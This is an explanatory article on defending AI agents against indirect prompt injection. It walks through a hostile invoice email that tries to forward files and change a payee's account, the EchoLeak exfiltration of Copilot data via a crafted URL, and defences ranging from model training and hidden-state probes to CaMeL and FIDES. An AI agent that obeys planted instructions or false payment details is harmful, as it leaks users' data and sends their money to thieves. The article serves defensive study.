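# Defending AI agents against hostile content: model training, outside enforcement and what governance frameworks should require

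## Untrusted content, AI agents and where a defence can sit

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as an email account, a web browser, a command line or a payment service. Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning anything that neither its user nor the organisation operating it wrote or vouched for. This can include web pages, incoming emails, shared documents and the output of other people's software. If an attacker plants instructions in this content, the agent may follow them while doing a task for its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this attack indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the system. They found that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page, even if human visitors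 could not see the text.

Developers have tried to stop such attacks by making the model less likely to obey planted text and by putting limits around the model that hold even when it does obey. People disagree about how much to rely on each approach and about what a law or technical standard should require. Both disagreements depend on how an agent handles what it reads.

### The agent loop

The agent runtime is the software between the user and the model that builds the model's input and executes the actions the model proposes. It first combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text. It then splits this text into tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and passes them to the model, which produces more tokens. If those tokens form a tool call, such as an inbox search, the runtime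 executes it and appends the result to the text. The model then receives the whole, longer text and produces the next step. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

The problem starts when the runtime appends a result, such as an email the search found, to the same stream of tokens as the user's request. Runtimes usually mark where each part came from, and developers train models to respect these markers. But the markers are tokens too, and respecting them is a learned tendency that no program enforces. An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would be of little use, because people ask agents to follow setup guides or work through the requests in a shared document.

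### An invoice and two attacks

Suppose an office manager tells an assistant to pay today's invoice from a supplier the company has used for years. The assistant can read the inbox, search the company's files, send email and make payments. The company's accounts system holds the supplier's bank account number from earlier payments. In the inbox, next to the genuine invoice, lies an email from an attacker, and it contains two attacks:

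- (a) an order to forward confidential files to an outside address;
- (b) a statement that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number that belongs to the attacker.

If (a) works, the assistant does something the manager didn't ask for. If (b) works, the assistant does what the manager asked, with the right tools in the right order, but a single wrong value sends the money to a thief. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use an almost identical invoice to argue that a false payment account can corrupt a correct plan without any malicious instruction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls (a) "action switching" and (b) "parameter manipulation".

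*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for whether content like (b), which gives no instructions, is prompt injection. Under this test, planted content is an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to settle a refund and names the platform's order record as the basis for the amount. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The claim counts as injection because the buyer has no say over the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false reason would be misinformation rather than injection, and detecting it would ordinarily take independent evidence.

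By this test (b) is also injection, provided the manager expects the assistant to pay the account on record. If the supplier were new and had no account on record, the same lie would be harder to classify and much harder to catch. The wider definition suits agents that handle money, but it has a drawback. Whether a sentence is an attack now depends on who is in charge of what, and nobody can tell that from the sentence alone.

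False claims can also be at least as effective as orders. Zhang and colleagues wrote attacks that aimed at the same harmful outcome by different routes and ran them on five models, none among today's strongest. Without any added defence, false claims about the rules, the available options or the current state of affairs succeeded more often on average than attacks on the agent's objective. The team matched every attack to a task in which the lie would matter, so these rates measure how agents respond when the lie is relevant to their task. A real attacker's lie would often be irrelevant.

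Criminals have begun hiding instructions to AI systems in emails and web pages. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026, reports that the security company Barracuda found hidden text in an invoice email. The text told the AI summarising the email to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details, in the hope that an employee would then wire money to the attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found live websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the email campaign was.

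### EchoLeak

Attack (a) closely resembles one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many offices use. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mailbox, files and chats and passing it to a language model. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes how his group, Aim Labs, found that a single email from any outside sender could make Copilot leak that material.

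The victim did not have to open the email. When the victim later asked Copilot about a topic the email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. The model then followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address that led to the attacker. The victim's browser requested that address without a click, which sent the data to the attacker.

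Microsoft's defences included a filter, a program (often itself a model) that scans text entering or leaving an agent for signs of attack. The filter let the email through because the wording could pass for ordinary instructions to a colleague. The model then followed a stranger's instructions, and gaps in the conventional rules on outgoing links and images left a way out. Because all three failed, EchoLeak makes it harder to argue for putting the whole defence in one place.

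Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The programmer and writer Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products, which qualifies Aim Labs' claim to a "first". Aim Labs also had its own protective software to sell. In June 2026 Microsoft published a record of another Copilot flaw in the same general class, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

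### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen this kind of problem before. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and early websites often built those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who typed SQL into a name field could add their own commands, and the database would run them.

Parameterised queries fixed this. The program first sends the database a command with blanks in it, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then supplies the visitor's text to fill the blanks. Because the database has already finished looking for commands, it treats a fragment of SQL in the name field as a name. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern, that "detection lost and structure won", in the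 history of other attacks that confuse data with commands.

A parameterised query works because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell a command from a value. English grammar doesn't mark this difference, so no parser could tell the two apart from the words alone. For example, "Please forward the attached files to our auditor" is an instruction when the manager types it to the assistant, but data when it appears in an old email that the assistant is summarising.

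In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, technical director David C argues that language models do not distinguish instructions from data. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in theirs telling the system to approve it. A database engine treats commands and values differently at every stage, but inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever ‘next token’". Training models to favour real instructions, marking outside text as data and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection.

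He proposes a different comparison, to what engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. The assistant in the invoice example is a confused deputy because it can make payments and the sender of the hostile email cannot. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the people who build on it should reduce the odds of a successful attack and the damage it can do. They should do this mainly with deterministic safeguards that contain no language model and that limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

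His worry is partly about timing. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few were protected. Generative AI is spreading through offices in a similar way. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82% said employees used it in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

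The argument gives strong reason to doubt that a model can guarantee resistance to planted instructions, but it shows much less about how often a model will obey them. A model with no hard boundary between instructions and data might obey one planted instruction in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding what to deploy. David C's wording, "may never", allows for this range. Narisetty and colleagues go further, inferring that instructions and data must be separated outside the model, though they too accept that training and filters are useful as one layer among several.

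The comparison also does not cover attack (b). A parameterised query ensures that a visitor's text is treated as a value, but not that the value is true. A payment form that handles SQL perfectly will still accept a thief's account number. Likewise, a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still pay the wrong person.

### Four places for a defence

Defences can stop the hostile email at several points before it leads to a payment or a leak. A filter can scan it as it arrives. The model can ignore the instructions planted in it, and model-level defence aims to make this more likely through training or use of the model's internal signals. If the model follows them and proposes an action, the runtime can refuse to execute it. The infrastructure layer beneath the runtime can make the action impossible. This layer consists of sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments),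 network rules, identity systems, credentials and the gateways through which tools connect.

| Place | Against (a), the order to forward files | Against (b), the false account number |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Flags text that reads like an order to an AI | Has little to flag in an ordinary-looking notice |
| Model | Ignores the order | Prefers the company's record to the email |
| Runtime | Blocks email to outside addresses during a payment task | Compares the account number with the record before paying |
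| Infrastructure | Gives the assistant no access to confidential files | Lets the assistant's credentials pay only registered accounts |

Outside enforcement means rules that the runtime or infrastructure applies to an agent's actions, regardless of what someone has persuaded the model to attempt. Its strictest form borrows two older ideas from computer security, the reference monitor (a tamper-proof check that every action must pass) and the provenance label (a tag recording where a piece of data came from).

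Researchers classify defences differently. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) separates model-level, text-level and system-level defences. Narisetty and colleagues use two groups. They put filters with the model, even though a filter is a separate program, because hostile text can manipulate a filter that reads it. Their classification seems more useful for judging a product. The phrase "outside the model" can be misleading, since a runtime may ask a second language model to approve each action, and an attacker whose text reaches that model can try to fool it too.

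### Whom the defences trust

Claims about how well a defence works depend on a threat model, which defines what the attacker can and cannot do. The usual one treats the user and the operator as honest and everything else the agent reads as potentially hostile. That includes the supplier's genuine invoice, because a known supplier's mailbox can be hacked. The attacker can write to at least one of these outside sources but cannot alter the model or the software that enforces the rules. In Narisetty and colleagues' version, the attacker also knows how the defence works and adapts to it. Girrens and Wang grant the attacker somewhat more, including control of a third-party tool and of the description from which the model learns what the tool does.

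Trust in the user is the weakest of these assumptions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can get a user to copy a snippet from a website and paste it into the chat, where it has the user's full authority.

The same assumptions appear in governance frameworks, which are the laws, standards, official guidelines and company policies that set out what those who build or run agents must or should do. David C ties his advice to one of these, TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI. The most important parties for a framework to address are the developer, who trains the model, and the deployer, who puts an agent built on it to use. The office manager's company, a deployer, may be able to restrict which accounts the assistant can pay, but it usually cannot retrain the model.

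### AgentDojo

Most published figures on these defences come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), with 97 user tasks and a smaller set of attacker's goals. In the bank, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Later work uses a larger set, with over 900 combinations according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

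In each case, the attack text sits where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After the agent runs, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

The benchmark measures the share of user tasks that the agent completes, both with and without an attack. It also measures the attack success rate, which here means the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Neither measure means much alone, since an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

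AgentDojo's attacks mostly resemble (a), in that they give the agent a new task. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that a design which keeps hostile text away from the planning part of an agent could still fail when the injection only alters a result, for example by making the agent recommend the same hotel every time. A score near zero on AgentDojo is therefore evidence of protection against attacks like the forwarded files, but it is little evidence of protection against attacks like the false account number.

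## The case for training the model to resist

The main argument for model-level defence is that only the model sees a sentence together with its source and the user's request, and so can judge whether the sentence is an attack. Suppose the supplier's genuine invoice asks for a short confirmation email once the payment has gone out. A rule that blocks email to outside addresses during payment tasks will block both this confirmation and the theft of files, because it checks only the address. A model that has read both the invoice and the manager's request can judge that sending a confirmation is part of paying a bill and sending a bundle of confidential files is not, without anyone having to foresee the case and write a rule for it.

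A safeguard that keeps outside text from influencing any action would also rule out useful tasks, such as working through the requests in a shared document. Some attacks also lead to no action that a safeguard could block. When an injection only changes which hotel the agent recommends, the output is an ordinary sentence, and the model's own judgement may be the only way to catch the attack.

Training also reaches products whose deployers do nothing about security, because a developer trains a model once and every assistant built on it inherits the result. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI security company Gray Swan, says that companies hosting an openly downloadable model want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A deployer who adds no protection depends mostly on this built-in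 resistance, which varies widely between models in the tracker, launched by Gray Swan in late 2026. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave way 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%.

### Ranking, marking and separating text

Researchers first described four of the basic methods in 2024. The original test results are out of date, but the ideas are still in use.

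The **instruction hierarchy**, from OpenAI, ranks text by its source, with the system prompt first, then the user's request, then tool results. The researchers write training conversations in which lower-ranked text contains an instruction. They train the model to follow the instruction if it fits what the higher-ranked text asks for, and to answer as if the instruction weren't there if it conflicts. For example, if a user asks for an invoice to be paid and an email in the inbox says to forward files, a model that has learned this well pays the invoice and doesn't forward the files.

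**Spotlighting** changes the input rather than the model. Before the runtime appends an email, it marks the email's text, for example by surrounding it with delimiters, putting a special character between all the words or encoding all of it. The system prompt states that marked text is data the model should not obey. The runtime adds the marks after the attacker has finished writing, so they cover the attacker's words too. Microsoft uses the technique in its products, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

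**StruQ** combines a fixed input format with training. A small program puts the request in one slot and the outside text in another, separates them with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens that an attacker has typed into the text. StruQ then fine-tunes the model (continues its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) on inputs where the outside text contains planted instructions and the correct answer ignores them. **SecAlign** keeps the slots but trains the model on two answers to each example, one that serves the user and one that obeys the planted text. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second, so the model also learns what to avoid.

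These methods give up some of the flexibility that made the model attractive. A model that ignores every instruction in the data slot cannot work through the requests in a shared document. If the runtime moves the document into the instruction slot, anything an attacker has added to it moves too. The false account number is also a problem because it comes with no instruction to ignore. A source ranking could help if the model also learned to prefer the company's record to an email as evidence, but teaching a model which sources to believe is harder than teaching it which ones to obey.

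*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general objection. Agents are useful because language models are good at following instructions in context, and the paper argues that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at this. If that were always true, training models to resist injection would conflict with the developer's other work to improve them. The results of recent Claude models, given below, suggest that it is at most a tendency, since newer and more capable versions have also been harder to hijack.

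### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks but may not resist others. Developers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. An attacker model writes injections, and an agent built on a second model reads them while doing a task. The attacker earns a reward when the agent follows an injected instruction. The developer then trains the agent on the successful attacks, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without being hijacked, and can repeat the cycle against the hardened version.

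OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes such an attacker, trained through self-play to find a model's weaknesses before release. OpenAI built it because existing ways of attacking its models did not scale, and because its latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too near the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it more resistant. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, against 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The team retrained one copy of the model on each collection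 and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective attack on the copy trained on the larger collection succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The sample is small, and the rates are high because the team chose tasks on which simple attacks already worked, but the same pattern appeared in three of four setups.

The researchers think repetition is at least partly to blame. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it reuses the trick with new wording. Their system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker more for a new one. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. For an agent that has to act on what it reads, this check is a better fit than a blanket order to ignore outside instructions. The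 hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%, and ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

### Filters and detectors inside the model

Developers often add a filter to catch hostile content. A deployer can put the same filter in front of any model and update it without retraining the model. But the filter judges text with less context than the agent has, and Wen and colleagues note that attackers can evade it by rewording their attacks and that it also flags harmless requests.

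A filter can also disrupt the user's task when it correctly detects an attack. Help Net Security reports that under one attack on Qwen3-4B, the filter PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. PromptGuard discards the whole email or document it flags. In the invoice example, an attacker who hid an instruction inside the supplier's genuine invoice could stop the payment by triggering the filter.

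A newer kind of detector uses signals that the agent's own model has already computed. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, took these numbers just before the model produced its next output. They trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

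p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights, b a constant and σ the function that maps the sum into that range. A high score means the latest tool result probably contains an attack, whether or not the model is about to obey it.

The team trained probes on AgentDojo runs of eight open models and tested them on combinations of setting, attack and system prompt that were all new to the probes. Given one step with an attack and one without, the probes ranked the attacked step higher between 93.4% and 97.9% of the time, depending on the model. These figures are slightly inflated because the team picked each model's best layer by its score on the test data.

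A model can have a strong internal signal of an attack and still fall for it. Two of the models had the signal even before the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When Dong and colleagues read the models' written reasoning at steps the probe had flagged, they commonly found that the model either never mentioned the risk or mentioned it and went ahead anyway.

When the probe's score passes 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injection and does the same for the next three turns. On the hardest AgentDojo settings, the share of attacked trials in which the attacker succeeded fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B, from 44.0% to 7.0% on GPT-oss-20B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Adding the warning at every step cut Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on clean tasks from 92.4% to 82.4%, while adding it only when the probe triggered it cut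 the rate to 89.7%. A false alarm does little harm with this method because the agent keeps the document and only reasons about it more carefully.

The probes also held up against two adaptive attacks, but neither attack was a hard test, because neither searched for text that would lower a probe's score. In one, a language model rewrote injections until they fooled the agent. In the other, the team added a sentence telling the model not to represent the attack internally. Such a probe may also fail to catch the false account number. For two of the models, the probe's behaviour was best described as detecting tool outputs that contain a directive about how to respond, and a notice of new bank details contains no such directive.

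### What developers report for current models

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. It developed its current benchmark with Gray Swan and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and the control of graphical interfaces. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the results for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a separate browser test. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

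*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports two scores that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text, and 97.13% of indirect ones. The Google figures below come from Gray Swan's tracker.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 scenarios in coding, tools and graphical interfaces | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
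| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Not given | 2.87% | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |

The table cannot rank the three companies, because their tests differ and OpenAI gives no number of attempts for its figure. It does show that models now resist attacks well by the standards of a year ago. On Anthropic's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts broke Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, in 5.5% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison with OpenAI's model, but it came out in the same month that OpenAI described the common robustness tests as saturated. This suggests that a model can score almost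 perfectly on an old test and still fail often on a new one.

The zero failures in the browser tests also do not prove that the true failure rate is zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, a model with a true failure rate of about 2.3% would still show no failures one time in twenty.

Results also vary greatly with what the agent is doing, so a single figure for a model is incomplete. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. In a later coding test, an adaptive attacking tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to another VentureBeat article. The attacker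 may have improved between the two coding tests, or the newer model may be less resistant.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and has since replaced, are useful for checking this formula because they cover up to a hundred attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these results, which come from an older Gray Swan benchmark.

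| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured curve rises steeply and then falls well short of what the formula predicts. It closely matches what would happen if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the situations tested and no chance in the remaining 37%. The success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Other mixtures of easy and hard situations would fit the three measured points just as well.

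The curve could also flatten because the attackers run out of ideas and merely reword earlier attempts, which the Waterloo team's findings make plausible. In that case, a more inventive attacker would push the curve back up, whereas if some situations really are safe, persistence alone will not undo the protection that training provides.

On either explanation, 4.7% is an average, and a real attacker can look for the situations where the model is weak. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the two-hundredth, or 57.1% with safeguards switched on. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, so the curve flattened here too, but at a level that no company would accept for an assistant that makes payments.

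If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 3% after 15 attempts, somewhat above the measured 2.0%, and 18% after 100. The true figure for 100 attempts is probably lower if Opus 5's curve flattens in the same way, but we can't tell how much lower from the 15-attempt result.

An attacker can also spread attempts across victims. At a 0.2% success rate, one email to each of 10,000 similar assistants would hijack about 20 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Running the same model in thousands of offices helps the attacker, because an email that fools it in one office has a good chance of fooling it in many others, and the attacker can test the email on their own copy of the product first.

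A single email can give an attacker several attempts, because the model rereads it at every later step. In four-step runs of an undefended agent, Wen and colleagues found that injections arriving at the first step succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% at the second and 5.88% at the third. They attribute the difference to this rereading, but part of it is probably because an injection that arrives late leaves the agent few steps in which to carry it out.

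### What the developers concede

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. PYMNTS, reporting on Anthropic's defences, describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". Kolter, whose company sells testing to developers, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Independent researchers have broken many of the methods described above with attacks designed to defeat them.

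Developers continue the work because they think an imperfect defence is still worth having. OpenAI argues that methods for making agents robust must keep pace with agents' growing capabilities, which is why it built an automated attacker. Cutting successful attacks from one in twenty to one in five hundred spares most of the people who would otherwise have lost money or files. It also forces attackers to make more attempts, which gives the deployer more chances to notice them. And when the harm is a slanted summary or a bad recommendation, there may be no outside rule that can prevent it.

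The developers do not rely on training alone either. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as writing that with layered defences "the success rate for prompt injection attacks drops to ~0". The layers he listed were the model's own alignment, probes that detect injections, and Auto Mode, a Claude Code setting. That weakens the claim that a resistant model protects everyone who builds on it. A company that builds its own invoice assistant on Opus 5 gets the trained model but not Auto Mode, so it cannot assume that Cherny's figure applies to its product.

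## The case for checking each action outside the model

A company that cannot rely on the model to resist planted instructions can instead assume that it will one day obey one, and make sure that doing so has no effect. People who favour this approach treat injection as a question of authorisation. They judge the hostile email by who wrote it, and a stranger has no right to make the assistant send files or move money, however cleverly the email is worded. Narisetty and colleagues call injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem", because the damage comes from an action, such as transferring money or leaking a record.

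The tool call is the obvious place to check an agent's actions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, which have a fixed structure of a name and typed arguments. Ordinary code can therefore check whether an email's recipient is on a list without interpreting any English.

Checking actions outside the model looks strongest against an attacker who keeps trying. A program that compares an account number with a list never reads the wording of an injection, so rewording the injection doesn't change the result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues argue in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that critical uses in banking, medicine and large companies need guarantees of this kind. Companies often ask users to confirm risky steps in case the model fails, but Costa and colleagues warn that users tire of the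 questions and can be manipulated by attackers.

The guarantee covers only what the rules cover. The designs below differ mostly in who writes the rules, what the rules can refer to and how much useful work an agent can still do under them.

### Ideas from the 1970s

Narisetty and colleagues trace the approach to computer security work from the 1970s. Anderson's reference monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

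An agent can easily break these conditions. Suppose a company puts its check between the agent and external tools. If the agent also has a built-in tool that can send data out, that tool bypasses the check. If the agent can edit its own configuration file, it may be able to switch the check off. And if the check is a second language model that approves or rejects each action, nobody can verify how that model will respond to every text an attacker might write.

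Biba's integrity model gives every program and every piece of data a trust level, and adds the rule that a program drops to the level of any less trusted data it reads. No program may change anything above its own level. In the invoice example, the assistant starts at the manager's level and drops when it opens the stranger's email. It then may not authorise a payment unless a trusted channel, such as a confirmation from the manager, raises its level again.

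Applied literally, this rule would stop most office assistants from doing much of their work, because that work usually begins with something a stranger could have written. Costa and colleagues measured the loss by applying trust checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With no attack present, the agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on its Slack tasks. Most of the designs below are meant to keep Biba's protection without losing so much of the agent's usefulness.

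The designers also borrow three principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing anything that no rule allows. Economy of mechanism means keeping the check simple, which also makes Anderson's last condition easier to meet.

### Two models, one of them without tools

An agent can avoid Biba's penalty if the part that chooses actions never reads the hostile email. In 2023 Willison proposed a pattern with two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted content. Ordinary code stores each of the quarantined model's answers in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool by name without reading its contents.

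*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a companion pattern called plan-then-execute. The assistant lists its actions after processing the user's request and before retrieving anything else. If a system uses both patterns, hostile text arrives too late to change the list. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states formally that, with a fixed plan, an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong.

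A wrong answer can still do a lot of damage. In one of that paper's examples, the plan sends a reply that the quarantined model has drafted. An injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into the draft, and the plan sends them out with no change to the sequence of actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* adds that a tampered reply could carry a new injection to the user's colleagues. Separating the models therefore protects the choice of actions but leaves their contents open to attack. To protect the contents, the system also has to track where each value came from and who may see it.

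### CaMeL and the invoice

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds this knowledge to the two-model pattern. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter, itself ordinary software, runs the program and attaches a provenance label to every value. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the label records where the value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks the labels before a value enters a tool call.

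The sketch below shows how such a system could handle the invoice. It does not use CaMeL's own syntax.

```
1  mail    = search_inbox("invoice from the supplier", date = today)
2  details = ask_quarantined_model(mail, "Amount due? Account number?")
3  send_payment(to = details.account, amount = details.amount)
```

The planning model writes all three lines from the manager's request, before any software has opened the inbox. Line 1 returns the genuine invoice and the attacker's email, and the interpreter labels both as coming from outside senders. In line 2, the quarantined model reads them and answers the two questions. The interpreter gives its answers the same "outside sender" label, because it cannot determine which sentence in the emails influenced them.

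Attack (a), the order to forward confidential files, fails at line 2. Even if the order completely deceives the quarantined model, that model has no tools and can only fill in an amount and an account number. The program has no line that opens confidential files or sends an email, and nothing in the inbox can add one. If the quarantined model returned "forward the files" as the account number, the payment would fail.

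Attack (b), the false account number, goes further. The quarantined model reads that the supplier has changed banks and returns the attacker's account number, which looks like any other. Line 3 is the action the manager asked for, and the planning model wrote it without outside influence. If the interpreter has no rule about who may receive a payment, the money goes to the thief. The interpreter has the information it needs to stop this, since the label shows that the account number came from an outside sender, but it needs a rule that uses the label:

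```
rule for send_payment:
    allow if "to" came from the accounts system or from the manager
    otherwise stop and ask the manager
```

Under this rule the interpreter stops at line 3. To pay without asking the manager, the program would have to look up the account number in the accounts system and take only the amount from the email. Suppliers rarely change banks, so the manager will get few of these questions and will probably pay some attention to each one.

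The rule has limits that better labelling would not remove. The amount also has to come from an email, because the manager did not state it. If an attacker gets the quarantined model to read £1,000 as £9,000, the value's label does not change, so the company would need a different kind of rule, such as a spending cap or a comparison with the purchase order. And if the supplier is new, the accounts system has no number to look up, so the rule blocks the correct number as well as a false one.

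### FIDES

Some tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. If a user asks an assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar, the assistant has to learn something from the emails before it can decide what to do. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after the previous one, as in an ordinary agent loop, but controls what the model learns along the way.

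Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the software combines their labels:

- the result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted;
- the permitted readers are those who may read both, so R = R₁ ∩ R₂.

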